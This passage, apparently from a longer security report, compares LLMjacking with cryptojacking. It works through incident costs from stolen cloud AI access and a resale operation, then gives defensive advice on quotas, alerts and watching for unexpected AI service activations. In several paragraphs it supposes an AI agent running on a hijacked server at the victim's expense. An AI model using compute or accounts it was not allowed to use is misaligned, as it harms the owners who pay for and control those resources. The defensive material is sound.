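An owner who never checks telemetry may still notice the cost. According to Infosecurity Magazine, Google researchers who studied incidents from 2026 describe cryptojacking as a gradual use of resources, but warn that LLMjacking can cause "large spikes in fraudulent cloud charges" within hours. In some cases charges passed $100,000 in a day, and a few organizations lost as much as $1 million before they cut off the intruders.

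On paid cloud services, a thief can use as much computing as the account allows. Help Net Security's *Stolen AI access leaves companies with cloud bills* describes one such thief, who made more than 500,000 calls to AI models in under eight hours and cost the victim nearly a million dollars. That is at least 17 calls a second, at just under $2 each. Shivam (2026) reports a faster case from the security company CrowdStrike, with nearly 200,000 requests in two minutes, or about 1,700 a second.

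One hijacked server could not do this. In the earlier example, an H100 took about seven seconds to process one agent step with a 70-billion-parameter model. At that rate, 500,000 calls would take 40 days if handled one at a time. Batching would shorten this considerably, but the card's throughput would still be limited, whereas the cloud provider can spread the calls over many cards.

On a server that the victim owns, Google's contrast disappears and may reverse. A card mining at 385 watts all day would use 9.2 kilowatt-hours, which costs about $1.40 at 15 cents per kilowatt-hour. A card running an agent would average 198 watts because the agent pauses, and its electricity would cost about 70 cents a day. Neither amount would stand out on a company's electricity bill.

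In the cloud, mining can also run up a large bill quickly if an intruder uses stolen credentials to rent dozens of new servers. How fast the losses grow depends at least as much on whether the intruder can obtain more computing at the victim's expense as on what the intruder does with it.

The largest bills are also a poor guide to what a lone agent would spend, because much of this theft supplies a resale business. Help Net Security reports that the thief with 500,000 calls was supplying Jet Night, which sells access to AI models for about $60 a month, while comparable legitimate plans cost $100 to $250. Those calls came from many customers. A single agent taking 3,000 steps a day would make about one five-hundredth as many calls per hour. If each call also cost $2, the agent would add $6,000 a day to the victim's bill. A small firm should notice that at once, but a company that already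 spends $200,000 a day on AI might not.

Sysdig's *The Growing Dangers of LLMjacking* (2024) had already estimated that stolen model access could cost a victim over $100,000 a day. Google's cases now provide evidence of losses on that scale.

Bills can also arrive too late, since a cloud provider may update its charges only after a delay. Budget alerts often send a message without stopping the requests. Kaspersky's *LLM raiders and how to repel them* recommends monitoring AI use and setting quotas for different employee roles. A quota limits the loss even if nobody reads the alert. At $2 a call, for instance, a daily quota of 1,000 calls would limit the loss to $2,000 a day.

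The activation of AI services may give an even earlier warning, before the first expensive call. In several of the incidents that Google's Mandiant division investigated, the intruders turned on AI services that the victim had left off. IT Brief Australia describes another intrusion of this kind, which began with an exposed GitHub token. A company that doesn't use these services normally has no activations in its account log, so a single one is enough to justify an investigation.
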